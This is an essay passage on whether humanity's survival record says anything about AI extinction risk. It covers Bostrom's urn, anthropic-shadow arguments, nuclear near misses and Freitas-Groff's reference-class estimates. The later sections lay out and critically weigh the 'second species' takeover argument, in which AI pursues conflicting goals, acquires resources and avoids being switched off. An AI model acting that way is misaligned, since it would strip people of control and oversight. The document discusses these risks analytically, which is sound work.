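All these calculations assume that past and future cases are alike. The invention formula treats AI as another draw from the same set as dynamite and nuclear weapons, and the calculation for years treats 2027 as another year like 1957. The main objection to using survival as evidence is that technology grows more powerful. A medieval inventor could not have killed everyone even by trying, so medieval survival is very weak evidence that we would survive an invention that could.

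The best-known analogy for this problem is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have drawn many so far and none has been black, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

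To show what he means by luck, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

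Szilard could hardly have kept that secret for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Banning nuclear research would have led people to ask why, and governments could not have collected every piece of glass. Before long, a few people out of billions would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. The world avoided this mainly because physics happens not to allow nuclear bombs to be made from materials as common as glass.

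In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe add examples in which mass destruction could happen without anyone wanting it. In one, two rival countries could each destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, so each has reason to strike first out of fear. In another, burning fossil fuels warms the planet by 20 degrees Celsius instead of the few degrees that scientists expect, so people would devastate civilization through ordinary driving and electricity use.

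These examples show that some past inventions could have been much worse, but not how likely that was. To say that humanity was lucky rather than safe, Bostrom needs some reason to think that past inventions had a real chance of being black balls.

The urn analogy counts against the optimist's view only if the urn is layered, with darker balls toward the bottom. It would be layered this way because people generally make weaker inventions before stronger ones. Most of the 91 draws so far would then have come from a layer with no black balls, so they would be almost no evidence about the layers underneath. If the urn were thoroughly shaken instead, 91 draws without a black ball would mean that the next ball is probably not black, by the same reasoning as in Freitas-Groff's formula.

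If the urn is layered, far fewer past cases are useful. If only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens count as real tests, n is 2 and the formula gives about 17%, roughly thirty times the estimate from 91 inventions. That figure deserves little trust because it is just the initial 50% divided by three. Limiting the record to powerful technologies removes most of the evidence for optimism without adding much evidence for pessimism.

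The record of survival is unbroken only for humanity as a whole. Bostrom says that no human civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, but he notes that some have fallen to inventions made elsewhere. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and our own species' superior technology probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

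Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one black ball. By this he means that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become much better at stopping dangerous individuals or at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

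No amount of safe history could refute this hypothesis, and history can't do much to support it either, because the hypothesis concerns technologies that people may not have invented yet. A case for it has to rest mainly on what science suggests about future weapons and what people would do with them.

### Whether society's defenses grow too

Optimists can accept that technology grows more powerful but reply that society's capacity to respond grows with it. Medicine is the clearest example. Doctors today would have a much better chance than doctors in 1900 of containing an engineered disease, even one they had never seen. In terms of the urn, drawing some white balls makes the remaining dark balls less dangerous. If defenses grow as fast as threats, each new draw may be no riskier than the last, and humanity's long record of survival becomes relevant again.

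Steinhardt found that catastrophes have not become more frequent in step with economic growth, which fits this reply. But the finding concerns events far smaller than extinction, and a defense that works against famine might do nothing against a nuclear war.

Bostrom accepts part of the reply. He says that a vulnerability can open when someone makes a dangerous discovery and close when people can afford to protect themselves against it. The danger then depends on how long the vulnerability lasts. For some technologies, protection may never be possible, and he thinks nuclear weapons could be an example.

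Bostrom and van der Merwe worry that the warning time may be very short. They imagine researchers publishing a new technique in synthetic biology and a blogger explaining two days later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Two days would be too short for a government to build a system to stop that. Slow-moving dangers can also be hard to deal with. Governments have known about the danger of nuclear war for decades and could greatly reduce it by getting rid of most of their warheads, but they have disarmed only partly.

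We can't tell from humanity's survival whether threats or defenses have grown faster. Suppose that in one world the annual risk of extinction has been 1% since 1945. In a second world it rose steadily from zero to 2% today, and in a third it fell steadily from 2% to zero. The average risk is the same in all three, so humanity had roughly a 44% chance of surviving to the present in each. As Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, when the rate varies, a record of survival limits only its average over the period. Yet next year's risk would be about 1% in the first world, 2% in the second and almost nothing in the third. Optimists think our world is something like the third and pessimists think it is something like the second, but 81 years of survival are equally consistent with both.

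### The charge of circularity

Some pessimists think that history does show which way the risk is moving. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, another LessWrong essay, tries to argue for concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible, without assuming that AI systems will have goals or that progress will be sudden. Its main claim is that humans have gained a great deal of power over the past few thousand years and that existential risk is much higher as a result. It argues that AI will probably quickly give humans more power, at least for a time, so we should expect the risk to rise again unless something prevents it.

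It would be circular to cite the rise in existential risk as evidence that AI is dangerous if that rise included the risk from AI. The essay therefore leaves AI out of the history and argues that existential risk has risen even without it.

A commenter thought the argument was still circular. The commenter pointed out that until about 1945, technological progress had not put humanity's existence at risk, and nobody thought it had. Michael Faraday's nineteenth-century work on electricity increased existential risk only in the sense that it helped lead to later technologies, perhaps including dangerous AI. People who don't already believe those technologies are dangerous have no reason to count Faraday's work as an example.

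In reply, the essay's defender said that risk comes from dangerous technology in the hands of a poorly coordinated humanity, and from the steps that lead to such technology. The defender also argued that if only past catastrophes counted as evidence, nobody could say that bioweapons pose an existential risk, since they have never caused an existential catastrophe. In the defender's view, judging the risk at any time requires looking at how close humanity is coming to disaster.

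The commenter seems right about Faraday. Counting every precursor of a dangerous technology as a separate example makes the history look much more alarming than it is. But the objection does not apply to nuclear weapons. Test explosions, the size of arsenals and the behavior of governments in a crisis show that a nuclear war could kill billions, without assuming anything about AI. This supports the claim that at least one increase in human power made the world more dangerous.

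This also means the long history adds little. The essay describes a ten-thousand-year trend in which risk rises with power. But on the commenter's account, there was no detectable rise in extinction risk for nearly all of that time, and the increase came after 1945, from nuclear weapons and perhaps biotechnology. Two technologies are too few to establish a trend, just as they were too few to give a reliable estimate from the urn.

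## Does the fact that only survivors can look back distort the record?

If humanity had died out in 1962, nobody would be here to study its history. Some scholars conclude that we can't treat our survival as evidence that past risks were low, because we could never have observed our own extinction. If they are right, the historical case for optimism is much weaker, and calculations that use years of survival to put an upper limit on extinction risk set that limit too low.

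### The anthropic shadow

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) raises this problem for disasters that would destroy the whole planet. It argues that we cannot infer from life's nearly 4 billion years on Earth that such disasters are extremely rare, because all observers will find that their own planet has survived so far, however dangerous their part of the universe is. One such disaster is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. According to the paper, our survival does not even seem to rule out that vacuum decay sterilizes the average region of space every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky.

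Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's survival. If such disasters were frequent, almost all civilizations would arise on planets that formed early. Earth formed relatively late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they calculate with 99.9% confidence that these disasters strike less than once every billion years. *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a comment on their work, objects that the argument works only for disasters that prevent planets from forming as effectively as they destroy them later. The limit also doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or other dangers that depend on technology.

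*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody to observe them. The paper claims that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate how often such catastrophes happen.

People have used the same idea to defend failed predictions of doom. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a forum essay, points out that we can only observe doomsday preachers being wrong, and argues that, for all we know, they may be very good at predicting doom. If that is right, we could learn almost nothing from the long list of false alarms about whether to believe the next one.

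### Thomas's supervolcano

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks all this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he agrees that we could not have discovered a fatal catastrophe in our past. But he argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that whether we could easily have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

Thomas uses a simple model in which one person lives in each generation. Before each generation there is some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has some chance of ending all life. Jack, born after a great many generations, knows how deadly eruptions are but not how often they happen, so he counts the past ones. Thomas says Jack should expect the true rate to be close to the rate he counted, just as someone who has tossed a coin many times would expect the chance of heads to be close to the share of heads so far.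 Thomas reads Ćirković and colleagues as saying that the counted rate will be too low, though he finds their exact position hard to decipher.

Being unable to observe something does not in itself make evidence about it weak, although an analogy with fishing makes the shadow seem plausible. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than that and learns little or nothing about small fish from her catch. Fatal eruptions seem like the small fish, because Jack could not have found one either. But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. Something else must therefore have made her evidence weak in the original story.

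Thomas makes a similar point about survivorship bias, the error of treating cases that survived as typical of all cases. In his example, David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but David learns little about the diet from this, because he looked for people who had reached 100. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence that the diet is healthy. Thomas doesn't claim that either version matches Jack's situation exactly.

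To settle which is closer, he imagines Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack and is in no danger from volcanoes on Earth. She studies Earth's history and learns how many eruptions there were and that none was fatal. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so there is no shadow for her, and she can use the record in the ordinary way. But Jack knows everything about the eruptions that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has nothing to do with volcanoes. Thomas concludes that they should arrive at the same estimate.

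### The cancellation in numbers

Thomas sums up his analysis in three points.

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- (B) Given that life survived, the observed frequency of those events is evidence for a true rate somewhat higher than the observed one.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole is evidence for a true rate close to the observed one.

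Suppose life has survived 20 periods and two eruptions, each of which had a 10% chance of ending all life. The eruption rate could be 10% or 30% per period. At the lower rate, the chance of a fatal eruption in any one period is 1%, so life has a 0.99²⁰ chance of lasting all 20 periods, or about 82%. At the higher rate, its chance of lasting that long is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Survival alone therefore favors the lower rate by about 1.5 to 1, which is point (A).

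Survivors are more likely to have had few eruptions. At the 30% rate, for example, survivors would on average find eruptions in about 27.8% of periods. The table accounts for this.

| Observation | Chance at a 10% rate | Chance at a 30% rate | Odds favoring the 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 20 periods | 82% | 54% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Exactly two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 4.1% | 6.8 to 1 |
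| Both | 23% | 2.3% | 10.2 to 1 |
| Two heads in 20 tosses of a coin with the same chances | 29% | 2.8% | 10.2 to 1 |

Someone who looked only at the second row would favor the lower rate less strongly than the coin-tosser does, which is the effect in (B). Multiplying by the evidence from survival exactly makes up the difference.

The effect is much larger when eruptions are deadlier. Suppose each one has a 90% chance of ending all life, and Jack again finds two in 20 periods. Survival favors the lower rate by about 82 to 1. Given survival, the count favors the higher rate by about 8 to 1, because at a 30% rate, survivors would typically find eruptions in only about 4% of periods. Together, the two effects favor the lower rate by 82 divided by 8, or about 10.2 to 1, the same as for the coin.

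Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends only on how deadly eruptions are, which he already knows. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) makes the same point with an imagined catastrophe that might turn the sky green but kills nobody. People who still see a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes than average, but they should still estimate the catastrophe rate from their historical record and ignore the color of the sky.

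Thomas also explains an example from Ćirković and colleagues in which the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the estimate. Half of all periods in the example have an eruption and 90% of eruptions are fatal, so survivors would find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. The arithmetic is right, but it starts from a known rate and works out what survivors would see, whereas Jack has to infer the rate from what he finds. If he finds two eruptions in 22 periods, he should take into account that at a rate of 50%, life would have had only about a 2 in a million chance of lasting that long.

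The same reasoning makes the universe look safer when applied to Tegmark and Bostrom's model of vacuum decay. They concluded with 95% confidence that such events come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas raises that minimum to 4.5 billion years, using the age of the universe alone. He also finds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits on natural extinction need no correction for the anthropic shadow.

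### What the rebuttal assumes

Thomas's result depends on the premise that people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to the known chances. If Jill knew that the chance of an eruption was 30%, for example, she should be 30% confident that one would happen. This seemingly obvious premise is problematic because eruptions affect how many people ever live.

Suppose Jacob knows he is a person but has forgotten which one, and the world contains either 10 people or 100. His chance of being Jacob is one in ten in the small world and one in a hundred in the large one, so learning that he is Jacob favors the small world by ten to one. If a coin toss decided the size of the world, his confidence in heads can match the coin's known chance either before or after he learns who he is, but generally not both, unless he also treats his own existence as evidence for a world with more people.

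Thomas says he should match it afterward. He thinks it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins depended on what someone who had no idea who they were should believe. That seems reasonable, but he expects the premise to be controversial.

Rejecting it does not automatically bring back the shadow. In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Taylor (2023) applied the two main rival theories to the Cold War. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random person from whichever world exists. Under the self-indication assumption, they also treat worlds with more people as more likely from the start. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and the two were equally likely beforehand. Humanity's chance of surviving was then either 1% or 90%, so under both theories the less dangerous case is now 90 times as likely as the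 other.

Lukas Finnveden, replying to a forum post that shares Thomas's paper (Rose 2024, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*), pointed out that the two theories can disagree if more than one planet is inhabited. In his example, the risk of catastrophe on each planet is either 50% or 10%, with even odds beforehand. With one planet, survival lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36% under both theories. With two planets, it falls to about 38.5% under the self-sampling assumption and still to about 36% under the other theory. A complete anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%.

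Another participant, Trammell, traced the remaining gap to the doomsday argument, the claim that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early in its history. Finnveden found Trammell's explanation compelling. The doomsday argument may give people who accept it a separate reason for pessimism, but survival is still evidence of safety.

The argument that comes closest to a successful defense of the anthropic shadow also relies on there being many planets. If a million people play a lottery, we learn very little about the odds of winning from hearing that somebody won, but a player who wins learns more. Likewise, if the universe has enough inhabited planets, a few will survive even terrible odds, and their inhabitants will look back on a safe history. The disagreement is over whether our evidence is that some planet survived or that this one did.

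Crisford concludes that the shadow returns in full only if there are very many such planets and people think of themselves as a random draw from observers at their own stage of history. But it is hard to say which stage of an alien planet's history matches ours. Trammell and Finnveden knew of nobody who had argued for choosing that group of observers.

A statistician may still want to take our survival for granted, because we never observe anything else. Jonas Moss defended this view in the comments on Crisford's essay. Crisford replied with a thought experiment about two guns, one that fires once in a thousand pulls and another that fires 999 times in a thousand. Someone picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If they could learn nothing from surviving, they wouldn't mind switching guns for a second round. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving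 both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Moss agreed that this counts strongly against taking survival for granted, though he remained uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own nonexistence.

Will Howard worried instead that survivors would make bad decisions. In his example, players survive many draws from a jar in which red balls are fatal, and then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. No survivor has seen a red ball, so they will all trust the jar, including those whose jars are dangerous. Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Some invented numbers show why. If 500 players have a jar with a 1% risk per draw and another 500 have a jar with a 20% risk, about 409 of the first group and 6 of the second will survive 20 draws. Drawing again is the right choice for all of these survivors except the 6.

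*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin 2022) defends the anthropic shadow and adds a warning. If Earth has been very lucky, some catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off, like a pin touching an overinflated balloon. One example is a hypothetical natural reactor in Earth's core that has a 50% chance of sterilizing the planet in any 100 million years. The chance of surviving 4.5 billion years would then be about 1 in 35 trillion. On Thomas's account, such a small chance is an excellent reason to doubt that the reactor exists. But part of the warning holds even without the anthropic shadow, because a system that has long been stable under natural conditions can still fail when people push it beyond them.

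Overall, Thomas has the stronger argument. Survival is ordinary evidence, and failed predictions count against the people who made them. But even with no discount for survivorship, 81 years without extinction since 1945 is a short record.

### Ordinary selection

Even if Thomas is right about Jack, historians of technology are often in David's position, because their cases are not a random sample. A list of technologies in use, for example, leaves out the ones that people abandoned as too dangerous. In the 1950s the United States began work on a cruise missile powered by an unshielded nuclear reactor, which would have spread radiation along its path. It canceled the project in 1964.

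Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies, 10 of which could cause a catastrophe, and people recognize 8 of those 10 and never build them. Only 2 of the 92 technologies they build are dangerous, or about 2%, even though 10% of the proposals were. For a new technology that will face the same screening, 2% is the right starting estimate of the danger, but 10% is better for one that people will build regardless.

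People also forget dangers once somebody has dealt with them. In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years fixing them, little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had never been real. Experts still disagree about how bad the failures would have been. This forgetting makes technologies look inherently safe when people worked to make them safe. Correcting for it doesn't clearly help either side, since it reveals both more danger and more success in handling it.

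Writers also choose historical examples by their outcomes. An optimist might list electricity, cars and computers, which people still use partly because they turned out well. Leaded gasoline and asbestos were also successful products for decades, but they rarely appear on such lists. Pessimists make the opposite selection when they write mainly about nuclear weapons. As with past warnings, it would be fairer to choose the cases without knowing how they turned out. Freitas-Groff comes closer to this by using a general timeline of inventions, but a timeline still favors inventions that people remember.

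### Nuclear near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Near misses could show whether humanity survived the nuclear age because of luck or good safeguards, since they are when the safeguards were most needed.

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, U.S. Navy crews dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. The captain then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that he came so close to firing.

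On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing and ended the alert within minutes.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning.

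The 1979 case is mostly evidence of working safeguards, since the officers had independent sensors to check such warnings and used them. The B-59 case looks much more like luck, because the outcome may have depended on who happened to be on board. Petrov's case is a mixture, because the Soviet system left room for his judgment but another officer might have judged differently. Even then, Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to launch, and nobody knows what they would have done.

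Reed thinks that near misses weaken the evidence our survival gives for a low risk of nuclear war. Reed's *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* compares nuclear history with the argument that God must have designed the universe because its physical constants suit life so well. A common objection is that there may be many universes, and we naturally find ourselves in one that suits life. Reed argues that if this objection works, a similar one undermines the inference that nuclear war is unlikely because it hasn't happened.

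This is hard to apply to nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If a war killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths would have a record of it. Taylor's essay reports a related point from Michael Vassar, that people would probably rebuild after a nuclear war. So if such wars were very likely, many observers would find one in their past, and we don't.

The usual way of judging near misses may also exaggerate the danger. *nuclear war anthropics*, a forum post, quotes an interview in which Julia Galef tells Toby Ord that she would have given many near misses a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. She says that, taken together, these estimates make the absence of war so surprising that she doubts them. Ord agrees that very large numbers of near misses suggest something may be going wrong. If ten such events each had a 25% chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding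 war would be about 6%. If each had a 2% chance, it would be about 82%. The absence of war therefore favors the 2% estimate by more than 14 to 1, although someone with strong evidence about what happened in each case could still reasonably prefer 25%.

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, used near misses to estimate the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would lead to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives an annual risk between 0.02% and 0.5%. The estimate leaves out other routes to war, such as a false alarm outside a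 crisis.

The top of Hellman's range is 25 times the bottom, and the whole difference comes from the last two steps, which have no past cases to count. Those steps are also where luck and safeguards matter most. In Thomas's model, Jack knows how deadly each eruption is, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a nuclear crisis. We can't determine it from the absence of a full-scale war since 1945 either, because the chance of that would be about 98% at the bottom of Hellman's range and 67% at the top.

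Accidents with the weapons themselves give firmer evidence about one kind of safeguard. The U.S. Department of Defense listed 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. If each accident had carried a 10% chance of one, the chance of no explosions would have been about 3%. Some of the bombs didn't contain their nuclear cores and could not have produced a nuclear explosion, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. But the anthropic shadow can't explain the result, because a single accidental explosion would have left almost everyone alive to record it.

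The list of known near misses is also a selected sample. Governments keep many incidents secret, and the B-59 incident became widely known only in 2002. Writers also tend to repeat the most frightening version of an incident. The true number of near misses could therefore be higher than the published number, and the typical one could be less dangerous than the famous cases.

A disaster that has never happened can still be a high risk if each of its parts has happened separately. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, an essay against the anthropic shadow, imagines a game in which the player dies only if several coins all land the wrong way up. With two fair coins, a player might survive ten rounds and see each coin land the wrong way several times, but the chance of dying in the next round is still one in four. The essay's author replied that this has nothing to do with death, since the numbers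 would be the same if the player won a diamond instead. That is right, but the example still applies to nuclear weapons. Leaders have misjudged each other in a crisis, and warning systems have reported attacks that weren't happening. A convincing false alarm at the worst moment of something like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would be far more dangerous than either event alone.

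## Should AI be compared with new technologies or with new species?

Past inventions can tell us about AI only if AI is the same kind of thing. Many people who worry about AI think a better precedent is the arrival of humans, which contributed to the extinction of mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large animals. Someone who compares AI with electricity and someone who compares it with early humans can agree about all this history and still make very different forecasts.

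### AI as a technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for the technology comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's, but people and organizations remain in charge and more and more human work is controlling AI. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

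Some readers took "normal" to mean unremarkable, so the pair published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. It says that powerful technologies often have social effects that nobody predicted, and that AI is already having some. The pair think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and say they never sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They mainly take a mechanism from history. A new capability does little good or harm until developers turn it into products and people and institutions change how they work, which gives society many chances to intervene.

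Narayanan and Kapoor's argument differs from a base rate. They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it. Catastrophic risk is about unlikely outcomes, so their forecast could be right about what will probably happen even if the chance of catastrophe were one in ten.

The ITIF essay draws more directly on the history of technology. It counts about half a dozen general-purpose technologies in modern times and considers it unlikely that AI will match the impact of electricity alone. It traces AI's core ideas to the 1930s and 1940s and attributes recent progress to more data and cheaper computing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. It concludes that evolving rules and practices will keep AI's risks manageable, as they did with earlier technologies. If AI does matter less than electricity, its net effect on catastrophic risk will probably be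 modest in either direction, because it would also do less to prevent pandemics and wars.

### AI as a second species

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with forests. Bostrom, in a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, attributes this dependence to human brains and warns that humanity's survival could come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep control of their future once they have made something more intelligent than themselves.

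In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo sets out the premises of what he calls the "second species" argument. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans. Those systems will pursue large, long-term goals of their own, because many training methods reward goal-directed behavior. By default, these goals will conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complicated and developers lack good tools for shaping an AI's goals. The systems would then take control of humanity's future, leaving humans as only the second most powerful species on Earth.

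The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the most succinct argument for worrying about AI, but he calls it "very far from airtight logic". A short version is just that AI would be like a more powerful species, which is frightening. Ngo's version depends on all of its premises, and the history of gorillas supports only the last one, that greater intelligence brings control. That history isn't evidence about whether AI will have goals that conflict with ours.

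### The decline of the horse

Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, gives an example involving both a technology and a species. For nearly 6,000 years, human progress was good for horses, at least for their numbers. Even the railroad increased demand for them. It replaced horses on long routes, but it carried so many more goods and passengers that people needed extra horses for the short trips at either end.

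Then engines became better than horses at nearly everything. The economist Brian Albrecht reports in *You are not a horse* that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but only about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960. People had warned long before this that canals, railroads and even bicycles would make horses obsolete. They were wrong for decades, but engines eventually did make horses largely obsolete.

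Lowenstein's explanation is opportunity cost, meaning what an owner gives up by not using a resource another way. Suppose a horse earns its owner $3 a day, but the land that grows its feed could earn $5 a day growing wheat. The owner gives up $2 a day by keeping the horse. Economists often point out that people can gain from trading with someone who is better than them at everything, as long as each side does what it is relatively best at. Lowenstein replies that such trade doesn't guarantee the weaker side enough to live on. He thinks an AI with its own goals would face the same pressure to use the land and energy that people need.

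Some horses survived because people like them. The page *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, which accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the horse population still fell by more than 80 percent, and that a similar fall in the human population would be the worst event in history.

Albrecht objects that the argument leaves several steps unstated. A machine that can do some human work does not make humans obsolete, and horses had basically one job. A LessWrong post, *learning more from horse employment history*, replies that tractors also replaced horses in only a few tasks at first. Small improvements such as rubber tires then let farmers use them for hauling and on scattered fields. So the limits of today's AI don't show that it will never replace people more fully.

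A bigger difference between horses and people is that horses never owned the farms. Human owners decided how many horses to breed and how much land to give them. People today own the land, the power stations and the AI systems, and they can make laws to protect themselves. The horse's history suggests what might happen to humans who had already lost control of those things, but it doesn't show how they would lose it.

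### What the two comparisons imply in numbers

Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. Three of them matter most here.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
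| Newly intelligent species | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.52% |

The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars and bioterrorism. Their average risk is tiny because killing every human by accident is very hard. Freitas-Groff expects this class to underestimate the risk from AI, since an AI might pursue a goal that required getting rid of people. The figures for past inventions come from the survival formula discussed earlier, so they depend heavily on its initial 50% guess.

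As humans spread around the world, about half of all megafauna species (very large animals) went extinct shortly after people arrived, though scientists still debate how much the changing climate contributed. If humans are the only newly intelligent species that counts, the extinction rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff notes that the other great apes are intelligent too, and he knows of no extinctions they caused. Averaged over the eight living species of great ape, the rate falls to about 6%, and over some 450 species of primate, to 0.11%. These rates differ only because of which animals are counted as intelligent.

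He also had to decide how fast AI would act, because humans took thousands of years to do this damage. On one assumption, AI moves no faster than a biological species, and the estimates based on humans drop to zero for the first fifty years. On the other, the pace depends on the amount of computation, and AI could do as much thinking in fifty years as humans did over their whole history. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

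When estimates are this far apart, the average depends heavily on the method used. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, so one large estimate can dominate it. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very small estimates pull it down. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff reports weighted versions of both.

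By the arithmetic mean, the species comparison is more alarming than the comparison with inventions, at 6.69% against 3.94%. By the geometric mean the order reverses, and species come out at 0.52% against 2.78%. Someone who can't choose between the two classes and gives each half the weight gets 5.3% from the arithmetic means or 1.7% from the geometric means. (Another part of his document gives 8.24% and 0.91% for species, but the order still reverses.)

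The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one of the estimates is right but don't know which, and the geometric mean makes more sense if you think they are all rough guesses at the same number. The arithmetic mean seems to fit the species class better, because the estimates differ mainly over which animals belong in the class. That favors the higher figure, but that figure depends on the weight given to each definition, and Freitas-Groff chose those weights by judgment.

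Whether AI makes the world safer could depend on whether it adds 5.3% or 1.7%, since all of these figures cover only the risk that AI adds. On Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything else is about 7.4% per century, or roughly 3.8% over fifty years. If AI added 5.3%, total risk would rise even if AI removed every other danger. Total risk could fall if AI added only 1.7%, but AI would have to cut the other risks by about 44% or more. The comparison is rough because Ord's estimates also include permanent disasters that leave survivors.

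Across all his classes, including some he considers less informative, Freitas-Groff gets an average extinction risk between about 0.03% and 4%. He also estimates that AI would come to control, on average, roughly 16% to 26% of the resources now available to humans. The high figures come mostly from comparisons with governments and corporations (20% by the arithmetic mean) and from forecasts of how much of the economy AI could automate (about 30%). The figure for newly intelligent species is only 6%.

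That 6% shows how much depends on the measure. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their domesticated animals make up only about 4% of animal biomass (the total weight of living animals). Russell's worry is that gorillas no longer decide what happens to them, and neither number measures that. Control over resources can also exist without catastrophe. Governments control a large share of most economies, and the people who live under them mostly survive.

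### Testing the species comparison

Evolution gave animals their drives. Humans killed mammoths and cleared forests for crops because they had to eat and raise children. AI systems have no such history, and their developers try to train them to be helpful. Pessimists answer that an AI would not need evolved drives to be dangerous, because having more resources and not being switched off would help it reach almost any large goal. Freitas-Groff points out that this theory should apply to intelligent animals too. Chimpanzees have goals and are cleverer than most other mammals, but they have not taken over the forests they live in. This is some evidence that having goals and at least a chimpanzee's level of intelligence is not enough to make a species take over.

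Carlsmith raises a similar doubt about the link between intelligence and power. He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never had the power to decide the fate of mice. Humans also existed for a very long time before they could decide the fate of gorillas. Over the last part of that period, their brains changed little, while their tools, numbers and knowledge grew enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor think that tools are what make human intelligence special, and that AI is one of those tools. If so, better AI could add to the power of the people who use it. Pessimists can reply that people used their intelligence to invent the tools, and that AI systems can use tools too.

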